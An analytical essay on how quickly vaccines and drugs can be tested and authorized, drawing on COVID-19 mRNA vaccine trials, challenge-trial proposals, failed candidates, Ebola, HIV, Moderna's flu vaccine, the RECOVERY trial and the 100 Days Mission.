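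Some reviews were more cautious. *A Review of SARS-CoV-2 and the Ongoing Clinical Trials* described a vaccine as a "more long-term strategy" for preventing future outbreaks. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2* expected Moderna's first human trial to begin by the end of April, about six weeks later than its actual start. It also warned that quality standards and safety evaluation might take extra time because no mRNA vaccine had yet reached the market.

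This doubt lasted well into the summer. In May, Philipp Rosenbaum, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, called a launch before the end of 2020 "very optimistic" and thought setbacks almost certain. In August, Ng, Liu and Mahalingam (2020) predicted in *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* that DNA and RNA vaccines would "almost certainly take significantly longer" to get through regulation than conventional ones. Four months later, the FDA authorized its first two COVID-19 vaccines, both of which were mRNA vaccines.

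Moderna's forecast was closer. In May it planned to start phase 2 by the end of June and phase 3 in early summer. It met the first target and missed the second by a few weeks. This is weak evidence for trusting companies' schedules in general, because firms often announce ambitious dates and people remember the ones that were met. CureVac was also testing an mRNA vaccine in people by the summer of 2020, but its phase 3 result the next year was too poor for development to continue.

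The pessimists' caution about the science was reasonable. If the COVID-19 vaccine had needed a redesign, as Moderna's first Zika vaccine did, the company would have had to repeat months of testing, and the 18-month forecasts might have looked too short. Many forecasters erred in assuming that regulators and companies would work in roughly their usual order and at their usual pace. The four weeks between injections and the two months of safety follow-up took as long as planned, but organisations removed much of the waiting before and after these steps.

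## How much faster the vaccines could have been tested

Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine, but he gives no breakdown of the two months. The nine months match the time from the first human injection of Moderna's vaccine, in March 2020, to its authorization. Two months after that injection was mid-May, when the last of the original 45 volunteers had only just become due for a second dose. Regulators would have had antibody measurements from a few dozen people at most, and no evidence on whether the vaccine prevented illness.

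In late September, two months after phase 3 began, Moderna was still recruiting volunteers, and illnesses among the earliest ones had counted towards the result for only three weeks. Approval by then would therefore have required a different kind of trial or a decision to approve the vaccine without evidence that it protected people. Amodei's forecast for biology does not depend on the two-month figure, because it allows about a year for each drug.

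### How fast cases accumulate

Most of the uncertainty about a phase 3 vaccine trial's length comes from the wait for volunteers to fall ill. A simple formula gives the number of cases to expect:

cases per month = (N/2) × r × (2 − e)

N is the number of participants, r is the share of unvaccinated people who catch the disease each month, and e is the vaccine's efficacy, written as a fraction. The half given a placebo has (N/2) × r cases a month, and the vaccinated half has (N/2) × r × (1 − e). The formula is the sum of the two.

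In a trial with 30,000 participants, a monthly case rate of 0.5 percent without vaccination and a vaccine efficacy of 95 percent, about 79 cases occur each month. Moderna would then need about two months to reach the 151 cases it wanted for its main analysis, or 19 months if the case rate were a tenth as high.

| Monthly rate without vaccine | Cases per month (30,000 people) | Wait for 151 cases (30,000 people) | Wait for 151 cases (60,000 people) |
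|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 8 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 0.125% | 20 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 0.5% | 79 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 1.4% | 221 | 3 weeks | 10 days |

Moderna's trial protocol, *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2020), set the target of 151 cases. If the vaccine's true efficacy was 60 percent, that many cases would give a 90 percent chance of showing that it was above 30 percent. A more effective vaccine needs far fewer cases to show this. If efficacy were only 30 percent, the chance of at least 19 of the first 20 cases being in the placebo group would be less than one in a thousand.

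Moderna planned for a slow epidemic, assuming that 0.75 percent of the placebo group would fall ill over six months, or 0.125 percent a month. It also assumed that about 15 percent of participants would not qualify for the main analysis. At 60 percent efficacy, the formula then gives about 22 cases a month. With three months of recruitment and a six-week wait before a participant's illness could count, Moderna would have reached its first interim analysis around the start of January 2021 and its main analysis around May.

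The placebo group had 95 cases in two weeks of November, or about 1.4 percent a month. This was roughly eleven times the rate Moderna had assumed, so the autumn wave of infections saved at least two months compared with the plan.

If all 30,000 participants had joined on the first day and enough of them had quickly fallen ill, Moderna would have saved about 37 days. The company applied for authorization 126 days after phase 3 began, and the four weeks between injections and the FDA's two months of follow-up add up to about 89 days. Saving more time would have meant starting the trial sooner, watching participants for less time, or releasing the vaccine before the trial had finished.

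### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, so researchers don't have to wait for them to catch it in daily life. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed replacing phase 3 with such trials. The proposal came in March 2020, two weeks after Moderna's first human injection.

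In the plan proposed by Eyal and colleagues, doctors would first give unvaccinated volunteers increasing doses of the virus, to find one that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. This would take several weeks and could begin before any vaccine was ready. Around 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 would then receive either a vaccine or a placebo, wait for an immune response to form, and be exposed to the virus while in isolation. If the vaccine worked, researchers would give it to at least 3,000 more people, including older and less healthy people, in a safety study lasting several months. Eyal and colleagues thought the whole process might take several months less than a conventional phase 3 trial.

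Supporters of challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, compared the volunteers to people who donate a kidney or join a volunteer fire service, who also accept a risk for someone else's benefit. The risk was low for healthy young adults, and many of those living where the virus was spreading would probably have caught it anyway. Critics replied that the comparison with earlier challenge trials made the COVID-19 trials look safer than they would be. Doctors could cure volunteers infected with typhoid with antibiotics, as *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* points out, but they had no such treatment for COVID-19.

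Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, objected on more practical grounds that the benefit to society justifies the risk only if there is good reason to expect that people will get a vaccine sooner, and that a faster efficacy result does not guarantee this.

Safety follow-up would have limited the time saved by a challenge trial. If a suitable dose of virus had been ready on 27 July, Moderna could have begun a challenge trial and a safety study of several thousand people that day instead of phase 3. With four weeks between injections, two weeks for immunity to build and two weeks of observation, the challenge trial would have produced a result by about 21 September. But two months of safety follow-up after the second injection would have lasted until 24 October. The FDA's review took 18 days, so authorization could have come on about 11 November, five weeks earlier than it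 did. If the FDA had accepted one month of follow-up, authorization could have come almost ten weeks earlier than it did.

These figures assume that the virus was ready. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated trials starting on 1 August 2020 and found that which design was faster depended largely on preparation time. With 30 days of preparation, a challenge trial of a vaccine with 50 percent efficacy finished about a month before a field trial that checked its results every month and stopped early if they were good enough. With 90 days, the challenge trial finished about a month after the field trial, unless infections were rare.

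Berry and colleagues estimated that even their fastest challenge trial would take 221 days to reach a licence. Moderna's actual phase 3 trial led to emergency authorization in 144 days. Most of the difference comes from the 120 days that the 221-day estimate includes for preparing and reviewing a full licence application.

Britain's experience suggests that preparing a challenge study would have taken too long in 2020. The government commissioned one early that year, according to Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues' *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (2026). But *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* says the study responded to an open letter of 14 October 2020 and started in March 2021. On the Complex Systems podcast episode *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison*, Morrison dates the first British challenge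 studies to May 2021. Even on the shortest of these timelines, from October to March, preparation took more than four months, longer than the slowest case in the simulations. By March, Britain was already vaccinating millions of people.

That study also gave volunteers only the virus, not a vaccine. Its 34 volunteers were aged 18 to 30, and 53 percent became infected, mostly with mild symptoms. Nearly all of those infected lost their sense of smell, which recovered or greatly improved within six months. At that infection rate, a trial with 50 people in each group could still have shown that a very good vaccine prevented infection, but not whether it kept older people out of hospital, which governments most needed to know.

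Some of the delay was institutional. Morrison, whose organisation 1Day Sooner represents people willing to join challenge studies, blames ethical debates and timing as well as scientific readiness. Singapore's earlier attempts lacked quarantine facilities, local experience and clear rules. A country that kept isolation rooms, trained staff and an agreed ethical procedure ready could start much sooner next time, although it would still have to grow the new virus and find a safe dose.

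At the 2025 symposium that Kalimuddin and colleagues describe, European and Australian regulators agreed that challenge studies cannot yet replace large field trials of dengue vaccines, but they were open to considering evidence from both. Gerhard, Strom and Eyal (2022), in *Pandemic vaccine testing*, also recommend combining the two. This combination seems the best use of a challenge trial, which could quickly eliminate weak candidates and would be most valuable in an outbreak with so few infections that a field trial might take years.

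### Larger and earlier trials

A larger phase 3 trial would have been the least controversial way to speed up testing, but by November Moderna had more cases than it needed. Recruiting people who are more likely to be infected can have the same effect as recruiting more people. In *Quantifying Efficiency Gains of Innovative Designs of Two-Arm Vaccine Trials for COVID-19*, Johnson, Jackson and colleagues (2021) simulated "ring" recruitment, which enrols people at imminent risk of infection, and found that it made a trial considerably better at detecting a working vaccine. Moderna had already partly done this by recruiting health workers and others whose jobs exposed them to the virus.

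Starting phase 3 earlier could have saved more time. If Moderna had begun at the start of June, as soon as it had the key phase 1 blood samples, it might have finished up to two months sooner with the same evidence of efficacy and safety at the end. The extra risk would have fallen on the volunteers, who would have joined before the company had phase 2 safety data or animal evidence that the vaccine did not make the disease worse. Moderna might also have chosen the wrong dose and had to start again.

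AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford began their phase 2/3 trial on 28 May, according to the timeline from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two months before Moderna began its phase 3. Yet Britain authorized their vaccine on 30 December, 12 days after the United States authorized Moderna's. The virus was spreading slowly in Britain that summer, and the Oxford trials were smaller. By the formula, a trial with half the participants and a tenth of the infection rate takes twenty times as long to reach the same number of cases, which is more than enough to cancel a two-month lead.

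### Release before proof of protection

Regulators could have saved the most time by authorizing Moderna's vaccine based on antibody data. Moderna had this data for its first volunteers by the end of May 2020, so authorization in June would have come about six months earlier than it did.

However, nobody knew what level of antibodies protected people against the new virus. Berry and colleagues thought this made a licence based on antibodies unlikely, and the FDA's guidance asked for direct evidence of efficacy. Researchers needed efficacy trials to find the protective level, and this shortcut would have skipped those trials. A strong antibody response can also be misleading. Moderna's later cytomegalovirus vaccine produced more antibodies than natural infection does, but it failed.

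Russia came closest to trying this. On 11 August 2020 it registered Sputnik V after early trials in 76 people. The vaccine, developed by the Gamaleya institute, uses harmless viruses to carry the gene for the spike. Ng and colleagues, writing the same month, still listed it in phase 1. Interim phase 3 results published in February 2021 put its efficacy at about 92 percent.

But Russia gained little time from registering the vaccine early. It had few doses before December, so large-scale vaccination began there within days of Britain's. Moderna also expected to have only about 20 million doses by the end of 2020. Authorization in June would have helped the few people who could get a dose, perhaps the oldest residents of nursing homes, but general vaccination could have started six months earlier only if factories had also been ready six months earlier.

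Early release also makes it harder to find out later whether a vaccine works. People who can get the vaccine from a doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they have an even chance of getting a placebo. If a regulator releases a mediocre vaccine early, it may take a long time to discover the mistake.

### Candidates that failed

Several vaccines with plausible designs failed. CureVac's is the most instructive because its design was so similar to Moderna's. It used mRNA in lipid nanoparticles to make the same spike protein, with the same two proline changes. CureVac reported that phase 1 volunteers who received the chosen dose had about as many virus-blocking antibodies as people who had recovered from COVID-19. In phase 3, the vaccine's efficacy was 48 percent, just below the 50 percent the FDA required.

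Someone who knew Karikó and Weissman's work could have predicted trouble, since CureVac used ordinary uridine and had to keep the dose low. But CureVac's scientists also knew that work and expected ordinary uridine to succeed. People could have doubted the vaccine beforehand, but only the trial could show how much less it protected people. If regulators had relied on antibody levels, they would probably have authorized it. It would still have saved lives where people had no alternative, but millions might have received it instead of a vaccine twice as effective.

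The University of Queensland's vaccine failed for a different reason. It consisted of the spike protein itself, which the researchers held in shape with a "molecular clamp" made from a fragment of an HIV protein. The fragment could not cause HIV infection, but volunteers made antibodies to it, and some HIV tests gave false positive results. The developers stopped work in December 2020, even though the vaccine had produced a good response to the coronavirus and Australia had ordered 51 million doses.

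The researchers had warned the volunteers that this might happen, but they had not expected enough antibodies to interfere with the tests. A more capable reasoner might have chosen a different clamp from the start, which would have saved the whole round.

Merck dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 because they produced weaker immune responses than natural infection and rival vaccines did. One used the same modified animal virus as Merck's successful Ebola vaccine, so a platform's success in people against one disease did not reliably predict its success against another.

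The Queensland and Merck vaccines failed in small, early trials that took months. These failures are good evidence for testing vaccines in people, but they only weakly support waiting for phase 3 results. CureVac's result is a better argument for a large efficacy trial.

### The costs of delay and of haste

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* estimates that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the year after vaccination began. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published and 232 days earlier than it actually started. They estimate that this would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, more than half of them in lower-middle-income countries. Their estimate falls to 5.8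 million if governments had used the vaccines to lift restrictions sooner.

No shortcut in testing could have achieved that start date. It was only 35 days after Moderna's first human injection, and the scenario also moves the whole vaccine supply forward by 232 days. The 8.3 million deaths, spread evenly over those 232 days, come to about 36,000 a day, so starting even five weeks earlier could have saved more than a million lives if production had kept up.

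Berry and colleagues made a far lower estimate, that licensing a vaccine one month sooner would prevent about 8,000 deaths in the United States, or perhaps 32,000 worldwide. Their estimate was lower partly because they assumed a less effective vaccine and forecast from data up to June 2020, before the worst waves. Barnsley and colleagues could use actual deaths, including many that official counts missed. The value of speed in a pandemic is therefore very hard to estimate when officials have to decide how much risk to take for it.

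Governments also lost time after authorization, and faster trials would not have shortened that delay. In Brazil, an earlier start to vaccination could have saved another 47,000 people over 60, according to *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*.

Longer trials of the same size would have done little to find rare harms, which are one of the reasons for caution. When nobody in a group of n people suffers a particular harm, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. For the 15,000 people who received Moderna's vaccine in phase 3, that limit is one in 5,000. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in very roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 recipients, and Johnson & Johnson's in roughly one in 250,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case at the highest of those rates, a company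 would have had to vaccinate 150,000 people. Doctors found the disorder in 2021 by monitoring people after the vaccines were in general use, and they could have done the same after an earlier release.

Time matters more for harms that appear late or only after an infection. In the main example, people who had never had dengue before receiving the vaccine Dengvaxia were at higher risk of severe disease when they later caught it, so regulators now demand longer follow-up of every dengue vaccine. Animal experiments had raised a similar worry about SARS and MERS vaccines. Moderna's phase 3 trial gave good evidence that its COVID-19 vaccine did not have this effect, because nearly all the severe cases were in the placebo group, but that evidence depended on people in the trial catching COVID-19. Eyal and colleagues argue that a challenge trial would reveal this danger sooner and after vaccinating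 far fewer people, which is right if the young volunteers react as older people would.

Releasing a vaccine sooner might also have made people less willing to take it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out this argument in *My vaccine crackpottery*, though he sympathised with the case for speed. Between 16 and 40 percent of Americans, depending on the poll, said they would refuse a COVID-19 vaccine even after full testing, and more might have refused one that regulators had released after a month or two. Nobody knows how many more, so it is hard to weigh the added refusals against the lives that an earlier start would have saved.

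The balance between the risks of waiting and of vaccinating early depends heavily on age. Suppose COVID-19 would kill one in 500 older people during the months of waiting, and the vaccine would prevent 95 percent of those deaths. Early vaccination would save lives overall unless the vaccine killed more than about one in 530. A risk that large would almost certainly show up in a safety study of 3,000 older people if the deaths came soon after vaccination. For young adults with a one in 50,000 chance of dying from the disease, the break-even risk would be about one in 53,000, which even Moderna's phase 3 trial was far too small to detect. An unproven vaccine might also not work, which lowers the acceptable risk for everyone. In the autumn of 2020, the case for offering the first doses before the trials had finished was reasonable for older people but much weaker for the young.

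## How the COVID-19 vaccines compare with other vaccines and emergency trials

*Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines* (Mao, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) compares ten COVID-19 vaccines with eight others. The median time from the first idea to the first approval by a national regulator was 0.90 years for the COVID-19 vaccines and 14.16 years for the others. After approval, supplies of COVID-19 vaccines took a median of 0.92 years to cover 20 percent of the people who needed them in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 7.5 years for the other vaccines.

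Mao and colleagues chose the eight by hand from a list of vaccines supported by Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy them. They wanted examples of different diseases and kinds of manufacturer, and they advise caution about the results. The times ranged from 4 years for a polio vaccine to 34 years for a Chinese vaccine against Japanese encephalitis. With so few vaccines, one substitution can change the median a lot. If a vaccine that took three years had replaced the Japanese encephalitis one, the median would have been about 11 years. Companies also have little financial reason to hurry vaccines for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, so these eight may be slower than most. On the other hand, the sample leaves out vaccines that were never finished.

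The choice of start date matters more. The timelines for the COVID-19 vaccines start in 2020, after decades of preparation. If the count starts from Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper, Moderna's vaccine took just over 15 years, longer than the median for the other eight. The end date makes less difference. Russia, China and India allowed people to use four of the ten COVID-19 vaccines before phase 3 results were available, but leaving those four out raises the COVID-19 median only to 0.93 years.

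*Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* (De Jong, Hermans and colleagues, 2024) measured development time from the first human trial, which avoids having to decide when the idea for a product began. It covered 81 drugs and vaccines that the European Medicines Agency authorized between 2012 and 2022. The median time was 7.3 years, and half of the products took between 4.4 and 12.3 years. The BioNTech-Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest, at eight months each. The antibiotic oritavancin was the slowest, at more than 18 years. Its makers changed the manufacturing process several times, and an earlier owner withdrew an application for approval.

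Products for emerging diseases that were developed during an outbreak took 5.4 years less than others, after adjusting for factors such as the type of product and the kind of review. Without the COVID-19 products, the difference was 4.1 years, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 7.8 years. Outbreaks therefore seem to speed up development in general, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Because an outbreak brings money, political attention and patients at the same time, this comparison cannot show which of them saves time.

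Several hepatitis C drugs took only 40 to 52 months, even without an outbreak. De Jong and colleagues attribute this mainly to a new class of drugs discovered in 2010, which led to treatments that cured most patients and had few side effects. Researchers could also test for the virus 12 weeks after treatment to tell whether a patient was cured. This supports Amodei's argument that much better drugs can have shorter trials, at least when a blood test can quickly show whether treatment worked.

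### Ebola

Both studies include the Ebola vaccine Ervebo. It took 15.6 years from idea to approval, but only 61 months from the first human trial, so about ten years passed before anyone tested it on people. Canadian government scientists made it by putting the gene for an Ebola surface protein into a virus that mainly infects livestock. In 2005 they reported that a single dose protected monkeys. Canada later paid for a batch suitable for human trials, but few companies wanted to develop a vaccine for a rare disease that mostly affected poor countries. Human trials began in October 2014, after the West African epidemic had killed thousands of people.

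Researchers needed an outbreak to find out whether the vaccine prevented Ebola, but they could have run phase 1 years earlier because it enrols healthy volunteers. Much of the ten-year wait was therefore institutional.

The trial that answered this question began in Guinea in March 2015. Whenever doctors confirmed a new Ebola case, researchers found the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly assigned the whole group to be vaccinated either immediately or after 21 days. By July, counting from the tenth day after assignment, there were 16 cases in the delayed groups and none in the immediate groups. A larger trial in Liberia had started a month earlier with a plan for about 28,000 volunteers. It enrolled only 1,500 because the epidemic there was ending, and it could not measure protection. A trial can therefore start too late as well as too early, because it needs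 enough cases to measure protection, and reasoning about the vaccine cannot replace them.

European approval came four years after the Guinea result. Merck, which had taken over the vaccine, had to set up large-scale production and show that different batches had the same effect. People at risk got the vaccine before approval, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo used it in a 2018 outbreak under special access rules.

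### HIV

Researchers can make HIV vaccine candidates but don't know which design will work. Scientists identified the virus in 1983, and in 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Human trials began within a few years, but after four decades there is still no effective vaccine.

HIV changes so quickly that one patient can carry many versions of it, and a coat of sugars hides much of its surface protein from antibodies. It also copies itself into the DNA of human cells, where it can stay for life. Researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the COVID-19 virus because most people recover from it, but almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so they have no comparable example to copy.

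Each HIV vaccine failure has taken years to discover. A trial of about 16,000 people in Thailand began in 2003 and reported in 2009 that a vaccine had reduced infections by about 31 percent. Researchers adapted the vaccine to the strain common in southern Africa and began a trial of 5,400 people there in 2016. They stopped vaccinating in early 2020, after 129 infections in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group. More than ten years had passed between the two results. Two large trials of a different vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson, failed in 2021 and 2023.

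Predicting these failures would have saved many years of HIV vaccine research, while instant vaccine design would have saved almost no time. HIV is therefore a good example of a problem where better thinking could reduce the number of rounds of testing. But much of the missing information is about how human immune systems respond, and researchers can get it only from people.

Some HIV vaccine researchers now use small human trials as experiments rather than as tests of a finished product. They want to use a series of different injections to guide immune cells towards making antibodies that block many versions of HIV. In an early trial of the first injection, 35 of 36 vaccinated volunteers produced the kind of cell the researchers wanted. Trials like this need only a few dozen people and can give results in months, but they still have to be done one after another, because each injection has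 to act on the cells that the previous one produced.

### Moderna's influenza vaccine

Moderna's seasonal influenza vaccine, mFlusiva, is the closest non-emergency comparison to its COVID-19 vaccine, because the company, the platform and the regulator were the same. The first human trial of mFlusiva began in July 2021, and the FDA approved the vaccine five years and one month later, on 5 August 2026. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took about 22 months from its first human injection to full approval. *FDA Review of Efficacy, Immunogenicity, and Safety of mFlusiva (mRNA-1010)* (Raval and Brennan, 2026) gives the dates of the flu vaccine's phase 3 trials.

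| Phase 3 trial | Dates | People vaccinated | Version of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| P301 | June 2022 to September 2023 | 6,083 | Original |
| P302 | September 2022 to January 2024 | 22,410 | Original |
| P303 | April 2023 to June 2024 | 8,372 | Improved |
| P304 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 40,703 | Improved |

Moderna's original flu vaccine produced too weak a response to influenza B, one of the two main types of the virus, so Moderna changed that part of the vaccine. If the original had worked, the trial that began in September 2022 might have given a usable result after its first winter. The decisive result came from the winter of 2024–25, so a better first design might have saved about two years. The COVID-19 vaccine's first design worked, so a better one would not have saved time in this way.

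Flu trials also depend on the season. The last trial began in mid-September 2024 and counted cases until the end of April. Moderna needed 836 cases and had 968, so it did not have to continue for a second winter. If the company had been ready in January instead, it would probably have had to wait for the next season or move the trial to the southern hemisphere.

The trial was also large because good flu vaccines already exist. Moderna compared its vaccine with a standard one instead of a placebo, and found 26.6 percent fewer cases (411 against 557). Researchers need about 440 cases to detect a difference of that size, according to the formula for event-driven trials given earlier, but fewer than ten to detect an effect as large as the COVID-19 vaccine's. Moderna planned for more than 440 because it wanted to show its vaccine was better by a clear margin.

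Paperwork and review also took longer. Seven months passed between the last day cases counted and the application for approval, partly because safety follow-up continued until August. In 2020 the equivalent gap was about nine days. The FDA received the flu application on 5 December 2025 and at first refused to review it. ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026) reports that the agency reversed that decision after Moderna promised another study.

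The refusal had a scientific basis, though it came while US health officials were openly hostile to mRNA vaccines. US authorities recommend stronger flu vaccines for people aged 65 and over, but older people in the main trial's control group had received the standard dose. In a briefing document, FDA (2026) reviewers write that the control group should have received the recommended kind. The agency's outside advisers voted 9 to 0 in favour of the vaccine in June, according to ContagionLive's *mRNA-based Influenza Vaccine Advances Against HHS Resistance* (2026).

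The FDA gave Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine full approval for people aged 50 to 64. For older people it gave accelerated approval, based on antibody levels, and Moderna must confirm the benefit. Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (2026) adds that Moderna had missed the contracts for the 2026 flu season, so analysts expect little revenue from the vaccine until the second half of 2027.

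### Updated COVID-19 boosters

Companies have updated the COVID-19 vaccines much faster than they developed the flu vaccine, because regulators no longer ask for an efficacy trial each time the virus changes. Collecting new human data can still slow an update. Moderna and BioNTech started work on boosters against the first omicron variant in late November 2021, and gave them to volunteers to measure antibodies. Britain authorized Moderna's booster on 15 August 2022, almost nine months after work began, when newer variants had largely replaced the one it was designed for.

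On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers for boosters matched to two of those newer variants, BA.4 and BA.5. It authorized them 62 days later, on 31 August. The agency relied on human results from the earlier omicron boosters, mouse experiments with the new ones, and the safety record of the original vaccines. Later updates followed a similar schedule. The FDA's advisers chose the 2023 strain on 15 June, and the agency approved the new vaccines on 11 September.

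These update cycles are short because regulators already know that the vaccine works and roughly how often it causes harm, so they only need to judge whether a small change to the sequence will produce suitable antibodies. This leaves weaker evidence about how much each update helps. Some small studies in late 2022 found that the BA.4/BA.5 boosters produced about the same antibody levels as another dose of the original vaccine. Later studies of patients suggested that the boosters gave useful extra protection, at least for a few months, but most compared them with no booster rather than with the original vaccine.

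### The RECOVERY trial

Researchers can also get reliable answers about a new disease quickly if the outcome is common and the trial is simple. The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial tested treatments for COVID-19 patients in British hospitals. Its leaders drafted the plan on 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined nine days later. On 16 June, 98 days after the first draft, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

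Hospital staff entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The main endpoint was death within 28 days, which hospitals already recorded. Staff did not have to arrange extra visits or collect hundreds of measurements, so doctors and nurses could take part during the worst weeks of the epidemic. By June more than 11,000 patients in about 175 hospitals had joined.

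Among patients given dexamethasone, 22.9 percent died, compared with 25.7 percent of those given usual care. The benefit was much larger for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3 percent died with the drug and 41.4 percent without it. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them. The same trial found in early June that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce deaths.

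RECOVERY shows that a trial can be short even when the drug's effect is modest. The drug reduced the death rate by about 17 percent overall. By the formula, detecting a reduction of that size takes around 1,200 deaths, and the two groups had almost 1,600. A quarter of the patients on usual care died within a month, whereas about 1.4 percent of the placebo group in Moderna's vaccine trial fell ill in a month at the peak of the autumn wave. Because deaths were so common and so many hospitals took part, the effect became clear in three months.

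The researchers did not have to invent or manufacture a drug, and doctors had known the side effects of dexamethasone for decades. A new drug would have needed phase 1 trials and a factory first. RECOVERY is therefore good evidence that organisations can remove most of the delay from a late-stage trial, but it provides little evidence about the earlier stages. Its design would also save less time in trials for a disease in which patients decline over years.

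### A treatment for one infant

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug designed for him alone. He was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver cannot dispose of ammonia. About half of babies with this condition die in early infancy. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their colleagues designed the drug and went from diagnosis to the first dose in about six months.

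Researchers put KJ's mutation into cells and compared different gene editors to find one that corrected it. They then tested the chosen editor in mice with the same mutation, checked its safety in monkeys, and looked for unwanted changes elsewhere in human DNA. Meanwhile, manufacturers were preparing the drug for him. The FDA approved the plan within a week of receiving the application. KJ received a low first dose in February 2025 and two higher doses over the next two months.

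The drug carries mRNA in lipid nanoparticles, as the COVID-19 vaccines do, but the mRNA encodes a gene editor. A short guide RNA directs the editor to the mutation, so developers could treat a different mutation in the liver mostly by changing the guide. Ahrens-Nicklas and Musunuru had spent years practising on related diseases. Animal tests and manufacturing took much of the six months.

After treatment, KJ could eat more protein and needed about half as much medication. The results are encouraging, but one patient without a control group is too little evidence to tell how often such drugs work or cause harm. The doctors could skip phase 2 and phase 3 because they only had to decide whether to treat one very sick child who had few other options. A vaccine developer has to show that the vaccine is safe enough for millions of healthy people, which requires many volunteers even if the vaccine's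 design is perfect.

### The 100 Days Mission

After 2020, several governments and organisations set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of the next pandemic threat. CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit* counts the 100 days from the sequencing of a new virus to the emergency authorization of a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days by this measure. Melanie Saville of CEPI told Healio (2022) that about 1.6 million people had died of COVID-19 when that vaccine was authorized, compared with about 200,000 at 100 days. She added that the benefit would depend on how early officials recognised the outbreak and how long it took to vaccinate people.

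The safety rules of 2020 would make the 100-day goal almost impossible for a vaccine like Moderna's. Waiting between injections and for follow-up would take 89 days, leaving 11 days to design and make the vaccine, complete the early trials and review the results.

The plan is therefore to do most of the testing before the outbreak. Developers would build a library of prototype vaccines covering about 25 virus families, according to Devex, and adapt the closest one when a new virus appeared. The plan also requires having factories, trial sites and money ready in advance, and faster ways to tell from an immune response whether a vaccine is likely to protect people. Regulators could then treat the new vaccine somewhat like an updated booster. This seems reasonable if a related vaccine on the same platform has already prevented disease in people. It would be much riskier for a virus like HIV,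 whose family has no successful human vaccine.

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus that Ervebo protects against. Preparation clearly helped in the early stages of the response. CEPI funded three vaccines within two weeks of the international emergency declaration (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). The Serum Institute of India made enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford's vaccine in 14 days. The first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic.

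The later stages were no faster than in 2020. Oxford's vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026), 199 days after the DRC declared the outbreak. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 198 days to go from the publication of the virus's sequence to phase 3. By the end of November, the Ebola outbreak had 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026).

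Ervebo shows that the delay had causes besides design and manufacturing. It was already licensed for the related virus, and researchers wanted to know whether it also protects against Bundibugyo, but the efficacy trial started giving it to people only in late October, more than five months into the outbreak. The trial enrols the contacts of confirmed patients, so it depends on health workers finding those contacts. Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that case reporting and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout, and that CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding. AI could help make the next candidate vaccine sooner, but that would not fix weak case reporting and contact tracing or fill the funding gap.

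Funding for advance preparation has also become less secure. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, warned in January 2026 that budget cuts and the closure of major US programmes had disrupted the development of tests, treatments and vaccines. Its report found that the 100-day target was out of reach in many areas, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. In September, Norway and the United Kingdom together pledged up to $240 million towards CEPI's 2027–2031 plan (CEPI, 2026).

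The largest setback for mRNA vaccines came from the United States. In 2025 its health department cancelled at least $500 million of mRNA vaccine development, ABC News reports. That is more than the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues estimate the government spent on directly related research in the 35 years before the pandemic. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the money would go to safer and broader vaccine platforms, though infectious disease experts say mRNA vaccines are safe. The US government still supports some work in the field through its State Department, which is helping to fund CEPI's Bundibugyo programme. The next vaccine due to enter the trial is an mRNA vaccine from Moderna.

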